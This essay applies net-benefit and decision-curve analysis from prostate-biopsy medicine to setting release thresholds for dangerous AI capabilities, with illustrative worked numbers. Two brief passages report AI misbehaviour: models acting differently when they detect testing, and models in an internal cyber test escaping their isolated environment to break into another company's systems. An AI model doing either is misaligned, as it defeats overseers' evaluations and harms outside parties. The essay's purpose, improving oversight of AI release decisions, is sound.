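# Setting Release Thresholds for Dangerous AI Capabilities with Net-Benefit Analysis

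## The release decision and its two errors

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models before release for abilities that could lead to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. The company then has to decide whether to release the model, and it can make the mistake of withholding a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. If the tests stay the same, a stricter release rule means fewer dangerous models are released but more safe ones are withheld.

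Doctors face the same problem with screening tests, which miss some cancers and flag some healthy patients. Net-benefit analysis, a method from medical statistics, weighs the two errors against each other in a single number. In principle, it could do the same for the decision to release an AI model.

### What the tests measure

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can seriously help with, or itself carry out, severely harmful acts. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm," so an impressive skill is not enough on its own. The danger therefore depends largely on who is using the model and what they still lack. An explanation of uranium enrichment is of little use to someone without centrifuges, but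 it is more useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe how to turn a worry of this kind into a test. They start with the decision the test has to inform, then choose a threat, narrow it to a specific scenario, identify the abilities the attacker lacks, and set the level at which the AI model would supply them. In their running example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried about developers who already work at the site. They can already program and know the site, so there is little point in testing for those skills. But they may well be unable to move between machines inside a network while running malicious code, so the test should measure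 whether the AI system can do this. A possible threshold is that it can do so without standard security software detecting it. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because arguing about it after the results are in does much more damage.

Evaluators often report results as success rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, compared that OpenAI model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on attacks against real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any challenge in the top class. These gains are large, but to decide whether the newer model was safe to release, someone must also choose the score at which a model becomes too dangerous.

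The choice of test also affects the release decision. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a laboratory found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the multi-stage work. A developer that relied on the written protocols would have had more reason to hold back its model than one that relied on the laboratory trial.

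### Who tests, and who decides

Developers run these tests themselves, some also give access to outside firms, and governments test too. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, published a cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it was the second AI model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

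In the United States, an executive order of June 2, 2026 instructed national security agencies to build a classified test of cyber capability. If an AI model meets the classified threshold, the government asks its developer for up to 30 days of access before the developer releases it to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and judges who meets it. Outsiders cannot easily check either step. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not published its voluntary testing framework in September, after finalizing it in August.

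The order leaves the release decision with the developer. It creates no licensing or preclearance requirement, as Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable.

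Many large developers have written policies that set out in advance how test results should affect their actions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these policies as nested if-then commitments, in which a company applies safeguards it named beforehand if an AI model's abilities cross a set threshold. Safeguards are measures that reduce harm after release, such as usage filters, monitoring, restricted access, and protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could copy and run). The same paper warns that the real-world effect of these policies remains largely untested, and that companies may not keep to them under pressure. People usually also exercise some judgment between the score and the decision. In Gekker and colleagues' infrastructure example, experts study the results before anyone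 decides on deployment.

### Four possible outcomes

A developer can release an AI model, withhold it, delay its release, start with a few customers, or add safeguards. Errors are easier to count if we reduce these options to two. The developer either releases the model as it stands or "holds" it. A model is "dangerous" if releasing it without further safeguards would do unacceptable harm, so a developer that adds the necessary safeguards to a dangerous model before releasing it has made a correct hold.

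| | Held | Released |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | Correct hold: the developer prevents harm | Wrongful clearance (false negative): the public is exposed to harm |
| **Safe** | Wrongful hold (false positive): delay, lost benefits, lost revenue | Correct release: users get the benefits |

The terms in brackets come from medicine, where a test is positive when it finds disease. Here danger takes the place of disease.

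A developer that wrongly holds back a release loses revenue and possibly its place in the market. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose ground to less cautious competitors. Even short delays matter to developers. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis from a Washington lobbying firm, the May draft of the US order gave the government up to 90 days of early access, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The signed version gives the government up to 30 days.

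A wrongful hold also harms the public, because people go without a useful product. In cybersecurity it can make them less safe, since an AI model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders. CSIS cites a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Gekker and colleagues point out that, over time, people may stop trusting a test that is too strict, and then ignore it when a real danger appears.

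The harm from a wrongful clearance is what economists call an externality, because it falls mostly on people who had no part in the decision, such as patients in a hospital that attackers have shut down. Bengio and colleagues explain that a company has less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harms from AI. A developer that counted only its own losses would therefore tend to release too readily. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough," and points to food and medicines, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products. The argument for outside involvement is strong, although outsiders would not necessarily be better informed. *Risk thresholds for frontier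 AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) observes that companies know more about what their AI models can do, while governments have the intelligence on attackers and on society's weak points.

A correct hold does not remove every risk either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The harm came from the testing, so no release decision could have prevented it.

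### Counting the errors

Four terms are enough to describe how well a test helps with this decision. For illustration, suppose a developer tests 20 AI models, 5 of them dangerous and 15 safe.

- The **base rate** is the share of comparable AI models that are dangerous, before anyone sees a test result. Here it is 5 in 20, or 25%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of dangerous AI models that the test flags. If it flags 4 of the 5, sensitivity is 80%.
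- **Specificity** is the share of safe AI models that the test passes. If it passes 12 of the 15, specificity is also 80%.

A developer that holds every AI model the test flags will hold 7, of which 3 are safe (wrongful holds), and release 13, of which 1 is dangerous (a wrongful clearance). The chance that a flagged model is dangerous depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1 of the 20 had been dangerous, the same test would have flagged about four safe models and at most one dangerous one, so most of the flags would have been false.

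The fourth term, the **harm weight**, is how many times worse one wrongful clearance is than one wrongful hold. Suppose the developer in the original example lowers the score at which it holds an AI model back. The test now catches all 5 dangerous AI models, but it passes only 8 of the 15 safe ones. The change prevents one wrongful clearance but causes four more wrongful holds, so it is an improvement only if the harm weight is greater than four.

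A rule that looks cautious can hide this trade. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, notes that the common convention of requiring an AI model to pass every test guards against wrongful clearance and leaves the other error out of account. (Pollanen uses "sensitivity" for the share of good AI models that get through, which is the reverse of the medical usage here.)

Real developers cannot fill in such a count with any confidence. Measuring a test's error rates requires knowing which AI models were in fact dangerous, and developers know this in few if any cases. Wrongful holds are especially hard to spot, because nobody sees what the AI model would have done if the company had released it. Sensitivity may also be lower than it looks. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently during tests, so a test can miss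 a dangerous ability.

### Thresholds for computing power, capability and risk

Companies and governments set thresholds for training compute, capability or risk. A training-compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train an AI model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, US aviation guidance says that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues regard computing power as a very rough proxy for risk, useful only for identifying models that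 deserve a closer look. Training compute has since become an even rougher proxy, because developers can now improve results by using more computing power when the model is running, which a training threshold does not count. Risk is what people ultimately care about, but estimates of it are still unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

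None of these units removes the need to weigh the two errors. Koessler and colleagues say that choosing an acceptable level of risk includes choosing how many false negatives to tolerate for each false positive, and they favor a wider margin of safety where the harm is large or irreversible. Some industries put such a preference in writing. The Dutch nuclear regulator accepts a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people but only 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, so a tenfold increase in deaths lowers the acceptable probability a hundredfold.

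AI developers have mostly not done this. Bengio and colleagues found that developers' safety policies typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, and that companies often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through what they do. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that a new AI model had crossed a capability threshold, and added safeguards as a precaution. They accepted a chance of a wrongful hold to avoid a wrongful clearance, but an outsider can't tell from the decision how large a chance they would have accepted.

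One reason to publish the number is that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that the risk was acceptable all along. Another is that a common scale would show whether the company treats biological and cyber dangers of the same size in the same way. But Koessler and colleagues warn that a numerical limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates of risk, and that people will disagree about the values behind any number, including how much a human life is worth. Both objections would apply to a harm weight.

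A developer that doesn't state a harm weight still chooses one implicitly when it picks a cut-off. The developer with 20 AI models had to pick one of two cut-offs. If it understood the trade-off and kept the looser one, it acted as though a wrongful clearance were at most four times as bad as a wrongful hold. If it had chosen the stricter one, it would have acted as though a wrongful clearance were at least four times as bad. Inferring the weight this way requires assumptions about the base rate and the accuracy of the test, and both are uncertain for real AI models. It is also unclear whether a developer can state its weight and whether other people can then examine it.

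## Prostate biopsies: where net-benefit analysis comes from

Since 2006 doctors have had a standard way to state how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary procedure, and the usual example is the prostate biopsy. Doctors often start deciding whether to biopsy with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that tends to be more plentiful in men with prostate cancer. Most men with a high PSA level have either no cancer or a low-grade one that needs no treatment. A biopsy can distinguish these men from those with a more serious cancer, but it is invasive and unpleasant, and it sometimes causes an infection. Hoping to help doctors biopsy fewer healthy men, researchers have built statistical prediction rules that combine several measurements into an estimate of each man's risk. They then need to find out whether a given rule is good enough to use.

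### Why accuracy was not enough

Researchers have mostly judged such rules by their accuracy, reporting sensitivity and specificity or the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that the rule gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) argues that these figures have little clinical relevance. Nobody can say how high an AUC has to be before doctors should use the rule. If a new test has 10% higher specificity than the old one but 5% lower sensitivity, which test is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a disease than to treat someone unnecessarily, and the accuracy figures don't measure that.

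A full decision analysis does answer the question. The analyst lists every outcome, puts a value on each, and picks the action with the best expected result. But the mathematics can be hard to explain to doctors, and the method works poorly with continuous measurements such as a PSA level. It also needs information that most studies do not collect. A typical study of a new marker records each man's marker level and whether his biopsy found cancer. That is enough to calculate sensitivity, but a decision analysis also requires data on the harms of biopsy and on what happens to men whose cancer goes unfound. Vickers and colleagues suggest that this is why papers on accuracy vastly outnumber papers that use decision analysis.

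*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) describes a method that takes the consequences of a decision into account but requires only the data on which researchers tested the rule. The method replaces the list of values with a single number, the threshold probability, which is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. Analysts then vary that number to see whether the conclusion changes.

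### Deriving the threshold probability

A doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating a patient when the expected losses are equal. ("Treating" here means whatever the doctor does after a positive result, which for a high PSA level is a biopsy.) *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* has a table of example losses that makes the calculation concrete:

| | Disease | No disease |
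|---|---|---|
| **Treat** | 15 | 5 |
| **Do not treat** | 95 | 0 |

If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 15p + 5(1 − p) for treating and 95p for not treating. The two are equal when 80p = 5(1 − p), which gives p = 1/17, or about 6%. The doctor should treat only if p is above this threshold.

The same steps work for any set of losses. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, which is the loss from missing it minus the loss when the doctor finds it (95 − 15 = 80). Let C be the cost of treating someone who does not have it (5 − 0 = 5). At the threshold probability p<sub>t</sub>, the expected benefit equals the expected cost:

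p<sub>t</sub> × B = (1 − p<sub>t</sub>) × C

Rearranging gives:

p<sub>t</sub>/(1 − p<sub>t</sub>) = C/B, and therefore p<sub>t</sub> = 1/(1 + B/C)

The harm weight is the ratio B/C, which in the example is 80/5 = 16. It is not 95/5 = 19, because treatment cannot prevent the part of the loss that patients suffer even when the doctor catches their disease.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. A doctor who would biopsy a man only if his risk of cancer is at least 20% treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, without having to put a value on either. *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves* (Kerr, Brown and colleagues, 2016) calls this relationship a classic result in decision theory, so it was not new in 2006.

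### Deriving net benefit

The next step is to add up the benefits and costs over a whole population. Doctors call the base rate of a disease its prevalence. The share of all patients who have the disease and test positive is sensitivity × prevalence, and each of them gains B. The share who are healthy but test positive anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence), and each of them loses C. Compared with treating nobody, the average gain per patient is therefore:

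B × sensitivity × prevalence − C × (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Dividing by B leaves C/B in the second term, and C/B is equal to p<sub>t</sub>/(1 − p<sub>t</sub>). The result is the formula for net benefit:

**net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × p<sub>t</sub>/(1 − p<sub>t</sub>)**

Net benefit is the number of true positives minus the weighted number of false positives, divided by the number of patients. Missed cancers have no separate term, but each one lowers net benefit because it means one fewer true positive.

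Dividing by B also makes the unit true positives per patient. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that a net benefit of 0.07 is worth the same as finding 7 cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. A perfect test would have a net benefit equal to the prevalence, which is the highest possible value. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero, while treating everybody scores well at low thresholds, zero when the threshold equals the prevalence, and below zero at higher thresholds.

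### The 740 men

Vickers and colleagues' 2008 paper applies the method to 740 previously unscreened men who were advised to have a biopsy because their PSA levels were high. Biopsies found cancer in 192 of them (26%). The men appear to be the ones from Göteborg, Sweden, in the same group's *A panel of kallikrein markers can reduce unnecessary biopsy for prostate cancer* (2008).

The prediction rule used four pieces of information: the man's total PSA, the proportion of it that circulates freely in the blood, whether he was over 60, and whether a rectal examination had found anything abnormal. To draw its decision curve, the analyst takes these steps:

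1. Choose a threshold probability, such as 25%.
2. Class a man as positive if the rule puts his risk at or above the threshold.
3. Count the positives who had cancer and the positives who did not.
4. Calculate net benefit. At a threshold of 25%, each unnecessary biopsy cancels out a third of a cancer found.
5. Repeat for a range of thresholds and plot the results.
6. Do the same for any rival rule and for a policy of biopsying every man.

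The threshold determines both which men count as positive and how much weight false positives get. This is deliberate, since a doctor who is very worried about missing cancer should biopsy at lower risks and be less concerned about unnecessary biopsies.

Biopsying all 740 men finds 192 cancers and leads to 548 unnecessary biopsies. At a threshold of 25%, its net benefit is (192 − 548/3)/740, or 0.013. The paper gives results at five thresholds for this policy, a rule based on total PSA alone, and the four-variable rule. Biopsying no one has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

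| Threshold probability | Harm weight | Biopsy every man | PSA alone | Four-variable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.159 |
| 25% | 3.0 | 0.013 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| 35% | 1.9 | −0.139 | 0.043 | 0.094 |
| 60% | 0.7 | −0.851 | 0.015 | 0.055 |
| 80% | 0.25 | −2.703 | −0.015 | 0.019 |

The policy with the highest net benefit in a row is the best one for a doctor with that threshold. At 25%, the four-variable rule's net benefit is 0.104 higher than that of biopsying everyone. This is equivalent to finding about 10 more cancers per 100 men with no additional unnecessary biopsies, or avoiding about 31 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any more cancers. At 15%, the advantage shrinks to 17 fewer unnecessary biopsies per 100 men. The rule based on PSA alone has the same net benefit as biopsying everyone at that threshold, presumably because every man in the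 study had a high PSA level and so none had a predicted risk below 15%.

On the full curve, the four-variable rule beats biopsying everyone once the threshold reaches about 10%, and it beats biopsying no one up to about 90%. Vickers and colleagues suggest that real patients' thresholds plausibly range from 10% to 40%. A very cautious man might want a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but few men would require a 50% risk, since that would mean they thought an unnecessary biopsy was as bad as a missed cancer. The rule has the highest net benefit throughout the 10% to 40% range. The researchers built and tested the rule on the same men, which usually makes a rule look better than it is. But they found very little of this bias in samples with more than 20 cancers per variable, and this sample had 48 per variable.

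The comparison also leaves out the burden of the test, which was small here because the rule needed only a blood sample and a physical examination. For a more demanding test, the analyst can ask a doctor how many patients they would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtract one divided by that number from the test's net benefit. If the doctor would order at most 30 MRI scans to find one cancer, the analyst would subtract 1/30, or 0.033. Had the four-variable rule required a scan, this would have more than cancelled its advantage of 0.030 at the 15% threshold.

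### What counts as a cancer worth finding

The 2008 analysis treats all 192 cancers alike, although only high-grade ones benefit from early treatment. The results of a different rule, based on four blood markers, show how much this matters. *Potential Utility of Novel Biomarkers in Active Surveillance of Low-Risk Prostate Cancer*, a review article, reports that using this rule with a threshold of 20% on the 740 men in the Göteborg study would have led to 424 fewer biopsies. Doctors would have missed 31 of the 152 low-grade cancers and 3 of the 40 high-grade ones.

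These counts can illustrate the net-benefit calculation. The rule leads to 316 biopsies, of which 158 find a cancer and 158 do not. At a threshold of 20%, each unnecessary biopsy cancels out a quarter of the benefit of finding a cancer, so the net benefit is (158 − 158/4)/740, or 0.160. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of only 0.074.

Now suppose that only high-grade cancers count. The same 316 biopsies find 37 of them, and the other 279 are unnecessary. With the same weight of a quarter, net benefit is negative, so it would be better to biopsy no one. If the doctor considers a missed high-grade cancer nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the rule does slightly better than biopsying no one and much better than biopsying everyone. A threshold that is reasonable for one definition of disease may not be for another, so an analyst has to settle the definition before choosing a threshold.

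### How many biopsies to find one cancer?

Few doctors think in terms of threshold probabilities. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016), a guide in the medical journal *BMJ*, suggests asking doctors instead how many men they would biopsy, at most, to find one high-grade cancer. A doctor who answers 10 accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, which gives a harm weight of nine and a threshold probability of 10%. An answer of 20 gives a harm weight of 19 and a threshold of 5%.

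The guide calls this ratio an exchange rate and compares it to the one a wine importer uses. An importer who buys wine for €1 million and sells it for $1.5 million has to put both sums in the same currency to work out the profit. At $1.25 to the euro, the wine cost $1.25 million, so the profit is $250,000. Net benefit similarly converts unnecessary biopsies into an equivalent number of cancers found, then subtracts that number from the cancers actually found.

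The guide's example is an imaginary group of 100 men with high PSA levels, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Biopsying all of them, which is current practice, finds all 25 cancers but means 75 unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying only the men with a high level of a new marker finds 22 cancers, with 50 unnecessary biopsies. For a doctor who would do 10 biopsies to find one cancer, biopsying everyone scores 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 per 100 men and using the marker scores 22 − 50/9 = 16.4, so the marker is slightly worse. For a doctor who would do 20, the gap is larger, with a score of 21.1 for biopsying everyone and 19.4 for using the marker.

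Using the marker means missing three cancers to avoid 25 unnecessary biopsies. This is worthwhile only if a missed cancer is less than 25/3, or 8.3, times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which corresponds to a threshold above about 11%. A doctor could not have worked this out from the marker's sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 33% alone.

The question has to be about men who all have the same risk. A doctor who finds one cancer in every 10 biopsies on average will have biopsied some men at well over 10% risk and others at well under it, so the average is higher than the lowest risk at which that doctor acts. The 2019 guide's version avoids this problem by having the doctor think about patients with similar health and similar attitudes to the risks.

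Doctors will still give different answers, so the *BMJ* guide requires only a reasonable range of thresholds. In its example, a urologist has a personal threshold of about 10% but can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%, and some older patients waiting until 15%. The urologist rules out anything below 5%, partly because about 5% of all 70-year-olds have high-grade disease and nobody proposes to biopsy nearly all of them. The urologist also reasons that the risk of cancer should be higher than the risk of infection from a biopsy, which is about 4%. This argument is weaker because it assumes that an infection is about as bad as a delayed diagnosis. The upper limit is 20% because the urologist cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a higher risk. The range of 5% to 20% is lower than the 10% to 40% in the 2008 paper, which makes sense because the earlier range was for cancers of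 any grade and a high-grade cancer is worse to miss.

### The curve does not choose the threshold

The main objection to decision curves is that they don't answer the hardest question, which is where to set the threshold. Kerr and colleagues stress that nobody can find the right threshold from the curve, though it is tempting to try. Net benefit usually falls as the threshold rises, so someone who chose the highest point on the curve would set a very low threshold and biopsy almost everyone. Others choose the point where the rule's advantage over the simple policies is largest, which tends to give a threshold that is too high. Both methods fail because an analyst can draw the curve from predicted risks and biopsy results alone, and these contain no information about how bad a missed cancer or an unnecessary biopsy is. The analyst has to get the threshold from another source and can then read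 off the net benefit at that point.

Defenders of the method accept this, but reply that a decision curve shows the range of thresholds over which one policy is best, and so whether a disagreement about the threshold affects the decision. Two doctors with thresholds of 15% and 35% disagree considerably about the harm of a missed cancer, but both should use the four-variable rule. Kerr and colleagues agree that curves are most useful when there is no consensus. If everyone agreed on a threshold of 20%, they would need only one point on the curve.

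The reply works for the 740 men because one rule has the highest net benefit across the whole plausible range. It does not work for the *BMJ* guide's marker, which becomes worthwhile at a threshold of about 11%, in the middle of the urologist's range. Doctors with thresholds of 8% and 15% should make different choices about the marker, and someone has to choose between them or let each doctor decide. The curve still narrows the disagreement, because the doctors only need to agree on whether a missed cancer is more or less than 8.3 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

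The 2019 guide argues that doctors who have no idea what threshold would be reasonable could not use the prediction rule anyway. A man's predicted risk of 40% does not help a doctor who cannot say whether that is high or low. This is a fair point, but it shows only that doctors have to choose a threshold, and they may still choose badly.

Kerr and colleagues point out that the formula assumes every patient with the disease benefits equally from treatment and every healthy patient is harmed equally by it. If groups differ in these benefits or harms, each needs its own curve. In their example, a population consists of two groups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other with a threshold of 60%. Two prediction rules have almost identical curves for the whole population, with net benefits of 0.202 and 0.196 at 40% and 0.140 and 0.134 at 60%. The first rule works equally well in both groups.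 The second does worse than the first in the 40% group, with a net benefit of 0.143, but better in the 60% group, with 0.191. The combined curves don't show that the best policy is to use the first rule for the 40% group and the second for the 60% group.

### Comparing results across thresholds

Computer scientists developed a similar tool, the cost curve, which plots expected loss instead of benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, compared decision curves with one type of cost curve, the Brier curve, and proved that at any given threshold the same prediction rule comes out best on both. The two curves scale losses differently. Net benefit fixes the loss from a missed case at 1 and lets the loss from a false positive vary, while a Brier curve makes the two losses add up to 2. At a threshold of 10%, for example,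 the losses from a missed case and a false positive are 1 and 0.11 on a decision curve and 1.8 and 0.2 on a Brier curve. The ratio is nine to one on both, so the choice of rule is the same, but the conversion between the scales changes with the threshold. This matters when combining results from several thresholds into one score, perhaps because doctors use different thresholds for different patients. Millard and colleagues found that the assumption behind each scale holds only in special cases. Older men, for instance, may warrant a higher threshold for biopsy both because they have fewer years of life to lose from a missed cancer and because they are more likely to suffer complications. A decision curve holds the loss from a missed cancer constant, so an analyst who wanted a single score for men of all ages would have to estimate how both losses change with age.

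## A worked release gate for an AI model

To apply net-benefit analysis to a release decision, we can replace the patient with an AI model, the biopsy with a hold on release, and the prediction rule with a dangerous capability evaluation. No published work appears to have applied decision curves by name to AI releases. The numbers below are therefore illustrative and don't describe any real test or developer.

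### Weighing the errors

Suppose developers test 1,000 comparable AI models, of which 20 are dangerous (a base rate of 2%). The test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. Under a rule known as a release gate, the developers hold back every model the test flags and release the rest.

| | Held | Released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Safe** | 196 | 784 | 980 |
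| **Total** | 214 | 786 | 1,000 |

Most of the held AI models are safe, as usual when the base rate is low. Whether 196 wrongful holds are a reasonable price for catching 18 dangerous AI models depends on the harm weight, L. Suppose L is 100, which gives a threshold probability of 1/101, or about 1%. Each wrongful hold then cancels out a hundredth of a correct one, so the net benefit per 1,000 AI models is:

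- using the gate: 18 − 196/100 = 16.0
- holding everything: 20 − 980/100 = 10.2
- releasing everything: 0

The gate is the best of the three policies. Compared with holding every AI model, it avoids 784 wrongful holds but lets through two dangerous models, which is as bad as 200 wrongful holds. The net gain is equivalent to avoiding 584 wrongful holds.

### When the test result should change the decision

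The gate is not the best policy at every harm weight:

| Harm weight | Threshold probability | Release everything | Use the gate | Hold everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | **0** | −21.2 | −176.0 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0 | **8.2** | −29.0 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0 | **16.0** | 10.2 |
| 300 | 0.3% | 0 | **17.3** | 16.7 |
| 500 | 0.2% | 0 | 17.6 | **18.0** |

The limits of the range in which the gate is best follow from the net-benefit formula. The gate beats releasing everything when its net benefit is above zero:

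sensitivity × base rate > (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)/L

Solving for L gives the lower limit:

**L > (1 − specificity)(1 − base rate)/(sensitivity × base rate)** = 0.196/0.018 ≈ 11

Compared with holding everything, the gate loses some correct holds but avoids many wrongful ones. It is better when the wrongful holds it avoids, divided by L, outnumber the correct holds it loses:

specificity × (1 − base rate)/L > (1 − sensitivity) × base rate

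This gives the upper limit:

**L < specificity(1 − base rate)/((1 − sensitivity) × base rate)** = 0.784/0.002 = 392

The probabilities of danger after the test explain the limits. Of the 214 AI models that the test flags, 18 (8.4%) are dangerous, and of the 786 that it passes, 2 (0.25%) are. A developer with a harm weight of 5 should hold an AI model only if the probability of danger is at least 16.7%, so it should release even the flagged ones. A developer with a harm weight of 500 should hold any AI model with a probability above 0.2%, which includes those that pass. The test is useless to both developers because neither would change its decision based on the result. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) derives the general rule that a test is better than treating nobody if the rate of disease among the positives is above the threshold, and better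 than treating everybody if the rate among the negatives is below it.

Doctors sometimes skip a test for the same reason. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* gives the example of a patient in Uganda who is so likely to have tuberculosis that the probability would still be high enough to justify treatment after a negative result on the Xpert test, so the doctor should treat without testing. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, Pauker and Kassirer worked out two limits on the probability of disease, one below which a doctor should neither test nor treat and one above which a doctor should treat without testing. They took the harms as given and solved for the probabilities that make a test useful, whereas the gate calculation takes the base rate as given and solves for the harm weights.

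The upper limit is 36 times the lower one. A different base rate would change both limits by the same factor, so only a more accurate test could increase this ratio. If the test is no better than a coin toss, both limits are 49 and there is no range between them. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, reaches the same result with signal detection theory, a method for choosing cut-offs on uncertain evidence, and uses it to explain why people who don't trust the science become polarized. Suppose one official has a harm weight of 40 and another has one of 60. If both trust the illustrative test, both should use the gate. If neither trusts it, the first should release every AI model and the second should hold every one, even though their values are similar.

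Kaivanto also doubts that anyone can identify how bad each kind of error would be for general-purpose AI, because its possible uses, both legitimate and malicious, are open-ended. This is a serious objection to any precise harm weight, but the developers in the example only have to be confident that the true figure is between 11 and 392. They would make the same decisions with a harm weight of 50, for example, as with one of 200.

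### Similar rules in research on AI testing

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) contains the closest calculation to this one in the AI literature. Kaur's loss ratio, L, is the loss from deploying an unsafe AI model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay, which is the same as the harm weight. Under Kaur's rule, a developer should deploy if the odds of danger after testing are no higher than 1/L. In the illustrative example, the odds before the test are 1 to 49. A pass divides them by 8, to 1 to 392, and a flag multiplies them by 4.5, to about 1 to 11. At a harm weight of 100, the developers should therefore release the AI models that pass and hold the ones that the test flags. The rule gives the same two limits as net benefit because both methods compare the probability of danger with the same threshold. Kaur uses the rule to work out how much evidence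 a developer needs, but doesn't compare policies across a range of harm weights, as a decision curve would.

Pollanen sets a reliability target for the gate instead of a harm weight. In one example, a team has 500 checkpoints (versions of an AI model saved during training), of which about 10 meet the requirements for deployment. The team runs 12 tests on each checkpoint and wants at least 99% of those it clears to meet the requirements. Even if it clears only checkpoints that pass every test, 93.7% of them would meet the requirements, so under Pollanen's rule no available gate meets the target.

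A reliability target implies a harm weight. If 99% of the cleared checkpoints are acceptable, there are 99 good ones for each bad one, so using the gate is better than holding everything as long as the harm weight is below 99. The strictest gate misses that target, reaching 93.7%, which lowers the limit to about 15. A team with a harm weight of 10 would still do better to use that gate than to hold all 500 checkpoints, while a team with a harm weight of 100 should hold them all. If both teams insisted on 99%, they would both hold everything, which would be a mistake for the first team. A team that picks 99% because it sounds safe may therefore be adopting a harm weight it would not defend.

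### Few releases and unknown outcomes

A hospital sees thousands of patients, while a developer may release only a handful of AI models a year. This does not affect the decision rule, since a developer can apply a threshold probability to a single model, as a doctor can to a single patient. But it makes the inputs much harder to estimate, because a developer releasing ten models a year would need a century to accumulate the 1,000 in the example.

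A short record is also weak evidence of whether a gate works, because a developer that ignored its tests would probably have a clean record too. With a base rate of 2%, such a developer would have an 82% chance of releasing no dangerous AI models if it released ten, compared with 98% for a developer that tested ten and used the gate.

Pollanen calculates how much data it would take to certify a gate statistically. One demanding case has 100 bad candidates for every good one and a target of 99%. A team choosing among 20 gates would then need to test about 221,000 candidates that it already knew to be unacceptable, and the gate would have to clear none of them. Checkpoints from the same training run would not automatically count as separate observations, because they resemble one another. Combining data from several releases helps only if the gate's error rates stay the same, which is doubtful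 when each AI model is more capable than the last.

A bigger problem is that developers seldom learn whether an AI model was dangerous. The prostate researchers could check their prediction rule against biopsies for all 740 men.

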